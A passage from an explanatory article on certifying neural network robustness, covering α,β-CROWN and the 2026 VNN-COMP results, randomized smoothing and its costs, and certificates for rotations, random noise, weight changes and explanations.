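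The papers on auto_LiRPA, α-CROWN and β-CROWN turned the method into today's leading verifier. Zhang and Hsieh are authors of all three, but Daniel is not an author of any. The auto_LiRPA library uses graphics cards to compute linear bounds for many kinds of network, including the transformers behind current language models. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, taking small steps that each raise the bound. For the margin 0.5 + ReLU(x + 0.5), this would move the slope from 1 towards 0 and remove CROWN's artificial limit.

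β-CROWN adds the splitting. If the bound is still negative, the program picks an uncertain neuron and considers separately the inputs that switch it on and those that switch it off. It includes that condition in the bound calculation for each case, discards any case with a positive bound, and splits the rest again. With unlimited time this would settle every ReLU problem, apart from rounding errors. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, as it can for Reluplex, but good bounds eliminate many of them early, and a graphics card can process many at once.

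### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, came first in both tracks of the 2026 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, finished close behind. Like α,β-CROWN, it optimises slopes and splits cases. The competition has grown since 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams. The 2026 results list thirteen tools.

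SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives a rough idea of how much the splitting matters. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops. It proved 544 properties, about a quarter of α,β-CROWN's total. On a set of malware classifiers, it proved 120 properties to α,β-CROWN's 121. On two large CIFAR-100 image classifiers, it proved none, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The comparison is imperfect because SuperSimple ran without a graphics card and the organisers of the CIFAR-100 test had removed the images that plain CROWN could certify.

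These networks are far larger than those of 2018. One of the CIFAR-100 classifiers is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard image network. α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the problems in that test, each within 100 seconds. It also proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters, though some of the properties allowed only a single pixel to change. Transformers remain harder to verify, and on two small ones, with two and three layers, it proved 123 of 200 properties at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255.

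Certificates for useful radii still depend heavily on how the network was trained. Kaulen trained CIFAR-10 networks to be easy to certify, then ran α,β-CROWN on each network with 10,000 test images. At a radius of 2/255, the best network classified 66% of the images correctly with a certificate, and at 8/255 the best figure was 35%. Across all six networks, including two for Tiny ImageNet, α,β-CROWN left 5% of the problems unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

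A claimed proof may also be wrong, because a verifier is itself a program and may contain bugs. On the small transformers, a tool named ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may have a much better method, or it may be wrong. The competition's rules accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, and none did. Ladner and colleagues list requiring verifiers to produce proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal.

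## Certificates for larger networks and other kinds of change

In 2019 bound propagation could not produce useful certificates for the large networks that classify full-size ImageNet photographs. Randomized smoothing could, because it does not analyse the network's internal structure. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an image, takes the most frequent answer, and derives a certificate from how often that answer occurs.

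### How randomized smoothing works

Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose after someone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues were the first to certify an ImageNet classifier this way. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the largest radius that the method can guarantee. If f chooses the top class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, the answer of g cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

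R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the certified radius is about 1.16. An ℓ2 distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

The proof works by finding the worst classifier. Suppose there are two classes and an attacker shifts the image by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that gave the top class probability pA before the shift, the one whose probability for that class falls most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.5 lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.91 at worst, and a shift of 1.16 lowers it to one half. Because such a classifier could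 exist, nobody can guarantee a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

pA can only be estimated for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues' program selects a likely top class from 100 noisy copies, then classifies 100,000 more to compute a lower limit on pA with 99.9% confidence. It uses 1 minus this limit as the upper limit on pB. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the selected class, the lower limit is only 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

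They tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. The last column gives the accuracy when no certificate is required.

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Correct and certified | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger certificates but makes the classifier less accurate. (The paper's summary table lists σ = 0.5 for radius 2, but the limit of 3.8σ rules that out, and the full results show the 19% at σ = 1.)

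On CIFAR-10, a smoothed 20-layer network also had a higher certified ℓ2 accuracy than a seven-layer network that Cohen and colleagues certified with CROWN. The comparison gave smoothing an advantage, because the smoothed network was larger and was trained on noisy images, while the CROWN network had only ordinary training.

### What the gradient adds

A certificate based on pA and pB covers the same distance in every direction. Daniel's group tried to extend it by also using the gradient of the smoothed classifier, which points in the direction where the top class's probability rises fastest. In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) compute the lowest probability the top class could have at a nearby point, given the probability and the gradient at the original image.

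The two-pixel "cat" and "dog" network shows the benefit. Smoothing does not change the answers of a linear classifier like this one, and at (0.6, 0.4) the formula above certifies the full ℓ2 minimum distortion of 0.126. But the largest ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls that fit inside the certified circle have radii of 0.126 and 0.089, less than the minimum distortions of 0.133 and 0.1. The gradient shows that the boundary is straight and which way it runs, so the certificate can cover everything on the "cat" side and give the exact minimum distortion in all three norms.

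The gain can be far larger in high dimensions. For a linear classifier that gives equal weight to all 150,528 input values of an ImageNet photograph, the ℓ1 certificate would become 388 times as large.

Real networks gain less because they are not linear. The certified region reaches furthest in the direction of the gradient and least in the opposite direction. The ℓ2 radius depends on that worst direction, so it hardly grows. The ℓ1 radius grows more because it depends on changes to a single pixel, which are nearly at right angles to the gradient if many pixels contribute to it.

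The experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are consistent with this. Mohapatra and colleagues found clear gains for ℓ1 distance and for ℓ2 changes confined to the red colour channel, but only marginal ones for ordinary ℓ2 distance. Most of the improvement was at small radii. They show the gains as curves and give no overall figure. Smoothing with uniform instead of Gaussian noise still gave better ℓ1 results, though it does poorly for ℓ2 distance.

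Estimating the whole gradient would take about 10 billion noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion of an ImageNet image. The group estimated only certain norms of the gradient, which took 200,000 copies per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image. This shortcut works poorly for ℓ∞ certificates, where even 4 million copies of each CIFAR-10 image gave only a small gain.

In theory, higher derivatives could add much more. A Gaussian-smoothed classifier is so smooth that its derivatives at one point determine it everywhere, so a program given all of them could find the exact region in which the top class keeps more than half of the votes. Other researchers had proved that certificates based on pA alone cannot reach large ℓ∞ radii in high dimensions without a loss of accuracy. This result shows that their proofs do not extend to methods that use derivatives, but even the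 first derivative takes a lot of computation to estimate, so this way around the limit looks theoretical. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) independently derived tight certificates from the gradient, found "relatively modest improvements" and presented them as a useful negative result.

### Smoothing costs some classes more than others

The group also studied how smoothing affects accuracy. Gaussian noise moves an image with d inputs by about σ√d, which is about 28 for a CIFAR-10 image when σ is 0.5. If a class occupies a ball much smaller than that, nearly all the noisy copies land outside it, even when the original image is at the centre, so the smoothed classifier assigns the whole ball to other classes.

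In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) proved that with c classes, a ball-shaped region of radius R disappears once σ exceeds R√c/√d. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fit into a ball of radius √d/2, so for two classes the threshold is at most 0.707 in any number of dimensions. Cohen and colleagues used values of σ up to 1, but the theorem applies only to bounded regions, and a network's regions can extend far beyond the range of real images. The smoothed ImageNet classifier was still 44% accurate at σ = 1, so many of its regions must have survived. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues also proved that narrow, cone-like unbounded regions shrink without disappearing.

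The accuracy for individual classes shows the effect. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified its worst class with 78% accuracy and its best with 96%. After smoothing with σ = 0.5, more than three quarters of the classes had an accuracy of 0%, while one reached 98%. Some of the lost accuracy is probably simply because the network had never seen noisy images in training.

Training with noise repairs much, but not all, of the damage. The table gives the lowest and highest class accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained on 1, 10 or 50 noisy copies of each image at a time.

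| σ | 1 copy (standard) | 10 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67–94% | 76–96% | 68–97% |
| 0.25 | 55–90% | 68–92% | 48–84% |
| 0.50 | 46–84% | 51–84% | 0–87% |
| 1.00 | 22–73% | 28–74% | 3–64% |

With standard noise training, the gap between the best and worst classes grows from 27 percentage points at σ = 0.12 to 51 points at σ = 1, where the network recognises only 22% of cats. Ten copies help a little, but fifty widen the gap. Mohapatra and colleagues explain that noise in training enlarges compact regions, which partly offsets the shrinking. At high noise levels, some compact classes can even dominate.

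Raising σ also stops helping on average. Among correctly classified images, the mean certified radius rose from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3. When errors count as a radius of zero, the mean peaked at about 0.5 and then fell to 0.32. The paper recommends avoiding large values of σ, even though they produce the largest certificates.

### Smoothing compared with bound propagation

Smoothing certifies the result of a vote over many noisy copies of an image, so every prediction requires running the network on all those copies. Bound propagation certifies the network itself, which then needs to run only once per image. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with smoothing took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the program gave no answer for 12% of the photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies,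 that share fell to 1%, but each prediction took 15 seconds. An attacker can also alter an image to bring the vote closer to a tie, so that the program often gives no answer.

A certificate from bound propagation is certain, apart from software errors, while each smoothing certificate in these experiments had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Smoothing is also much weaker in the ℓ∞ norm, where the usual certified radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d. For an ImageNet photograph, the radius of 1.16 from the earlier example becomes 0.003, less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

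Smoothing works with networks of any size and design, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still calls it the state of the art in certification for this reason. *LipNeXt* (2026) weakens the case by scaling up a rival approach to networks with billions of parameters. This approach uses networks built so that their outputs provably cannot change faster than a set rate. That rate supplies the quantity that CLEVER could only estimate, and the resulting certificates are certain. *LipNeXt* also argues that smoothing's error rate, even when below 0.1%, is too high for security-critical uses, and that its thousands of network runs per image take too much computation. Smoothing remains useful for an already trained classifier that handles noise well.

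### Rotation, colour and brightness

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change nearly every pixel. The rotated image then lies far outside any ℓp ball that these methods can certify, although a person would still recognise the subject. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) introduced Semantify-NN, a method that adds layers in front of the network. These layers take a number, such as the angle of rotation, and produce the altered image for the network to classify. Bound propagation can then treat the angle as the only input and certify a range of angles.

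A change in brightness is an easy case because one ReLU layer can reproduce it exactly. A program brightens an image by adding b to each pixel value x and cutting off the result at 0 and 1, which equals ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(x + b − 1). If x is 0.9 and b is 0.2, for example, the formula gives 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.

The extra layers helped greatly with hue, a colour's position on the colour wheel. On a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, an ordinary ℓ∞ method with a separate limit for each pixel certified an average shift of 1.7°. Adding the layers raised this to 21°, and splitting the range into smaller intervals raised it to 58°. A grid search, which tries many closely spaced values, found wrong answers at an average shift of 87°.

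Rotation is harder because each pixel of the rotated image depends on different pixels of the original as the angle changes, and straight lines fit this relationship badly. Another difficulty is that when bound propagation certifies a set of images in one calculation, it also certifies every blend of them, and a blend of one digit at two distant angles may look like a different digit. Semantify-NN therefore divides the range of angles into intervals of half a degree and each interval into 100 pieces. It computes the limits on each neuron's input separately for every piece, then merges them so that it needs only one set of linear bounds per interval.

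On a two-layer MNIST network, these refinements raised the average certified rotation from 0.6° to 46.2°, close to the 51.4° at which a grid search found errors. The results were weaker on two CIFAR-10 networks, where the certified rotations averaged 14.8° and 10.7° and the search found errors at 37.5° and 30.8°. All these averages are for randomly chosen wrong classes.

A grid search alone proves nothing about the angles between its test points, however fine the grid. For shifts by whole pixels, a program can try every possibility because the number of shifts is finite. The rotation certificates also assume a specific formula for blending neighbouring pixels, and a tilted camera would produce a slightly different image from the one the formula gives.

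### Random noise instead of an attacker

A worst-case certificate can be needlessly strict if the only danger is random noise, such as that from a camera sensor. In *PROVEN*, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018) adapted the linear bounds of Fast-Lin and CROWN to random noise.

Suppose the linear lower bound on the margin has a coefficient of 1 for each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, and equals 7.84 for the original image. An attacker who darkens every pixel by ε lowers the bound by 784ε, so the bound reaches zero at ε = 0.01. If each pixel changes independently and at random by up to ε in either direction, most of the changes cancel out. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent random numbers strays far from its average, shows that the chance of reaching zero is below 1 in 10,000 for ε up to about 0.065.

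The actual gain is smaller, because a wider range of inputs makes the linear bounds looser. At a probability of 99.99%, PROVEN certified a 76% larger radius than CROWN on a two-layer MNIST network (0.0556 against 0.0316), but only an 11% larger one on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. Lowering the required probability to 5% would raise the MNIST radius only to 0.0582. Loose bounds are therefore the main obstacle to a larger radius.

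The 99.99% is the probability that random noise leaves the answer unchanged. It does not protect against an attacker, who can search for the rare change that alters the answer. In randomized smoothing, the 99.9% is instead the confidence in the estimate of pA. If that estimate is right, the certificate holds against every attack within the radius.

### Changes to the weights

Altering a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can also change its answer. In the two-pixel network, the margin is 3x₁ − 1 − x₂. If the 3, the constant 1 and the coefficient of x₂, which is also 1, can each change by up to η, the margin at (0.6, 0.4) falls by at most 0.6η + η + 0.4η = 2η. The margin there is 0.4, so the answer is safe if η is below 0.2.

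Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, developed an efficient way to compute such limits for neural networks. They considered both attackers who tamper with the weights and quantization, which rounds the weights so that a network fits on a phone or a small chip. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.25 moves a weight by at most 0.125, so it could not change the answer in the example. They report that a quantization method based on their certificates significantly improved the compressed networks' performance on new data.

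### Explanations

Some programs explain an image classifier's answer with a map of the pixels that mattered most. Several researchers had observed that robust networks tend to have more understandable explanations. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) argues that, conversely, training a network to keep its explanations stable makes its answers more robust.

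The argument is simplest when each map's values add up to the score of the class it explains. In the two-pixel network, the "cat" score exceeds the "dog" score by 0.4. An attack can reverse the answer only if the two scores together change by at least 0.4, so the values in the two maps must also change by at least 0.4 in total. If training prevents the maps from changing that much, the attack fails. The paper therefore uses the ℓ1 norm to measure the change across the maps for two classes. It reports that an attacker has difficulty hiding such a change, and that training for stable explanations can by itself defend against both wrong answers and misleading explanations. This is experimental evidence of robustness and does not certify each image.

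CORGI, a later method introduced in *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (2023), certifies explanations. It uses the bounds of CNN-Cert to compute a radius within which an attacker cannot substantially alter a class activation map, a common type of explanation for convolutional networks. It takes about a minute per image and performs well only on small networks, because the bounds are too loose on large ones. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses smoothing instead to certify the explanation pixel by pixel, without access to the classifier's internals.

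### Certificates in training

Two further projects use certification methods to train more robust networks. *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (2021) introduced SingleProp, which is meant to reduce the computation needed to train networks for larger certificates. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) applies verification bounds to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Its method, RADIAL-RL, penalises the program during training when small changes to what it observes could lead to bad decisions.

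Robustness to small pixel changes did not always extend to other changes. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) tested how programs trained with RADIAL-RL responded to changes in image brightness, contrast and rotation, and found that ordinarily trained programs were more robust to these changes.
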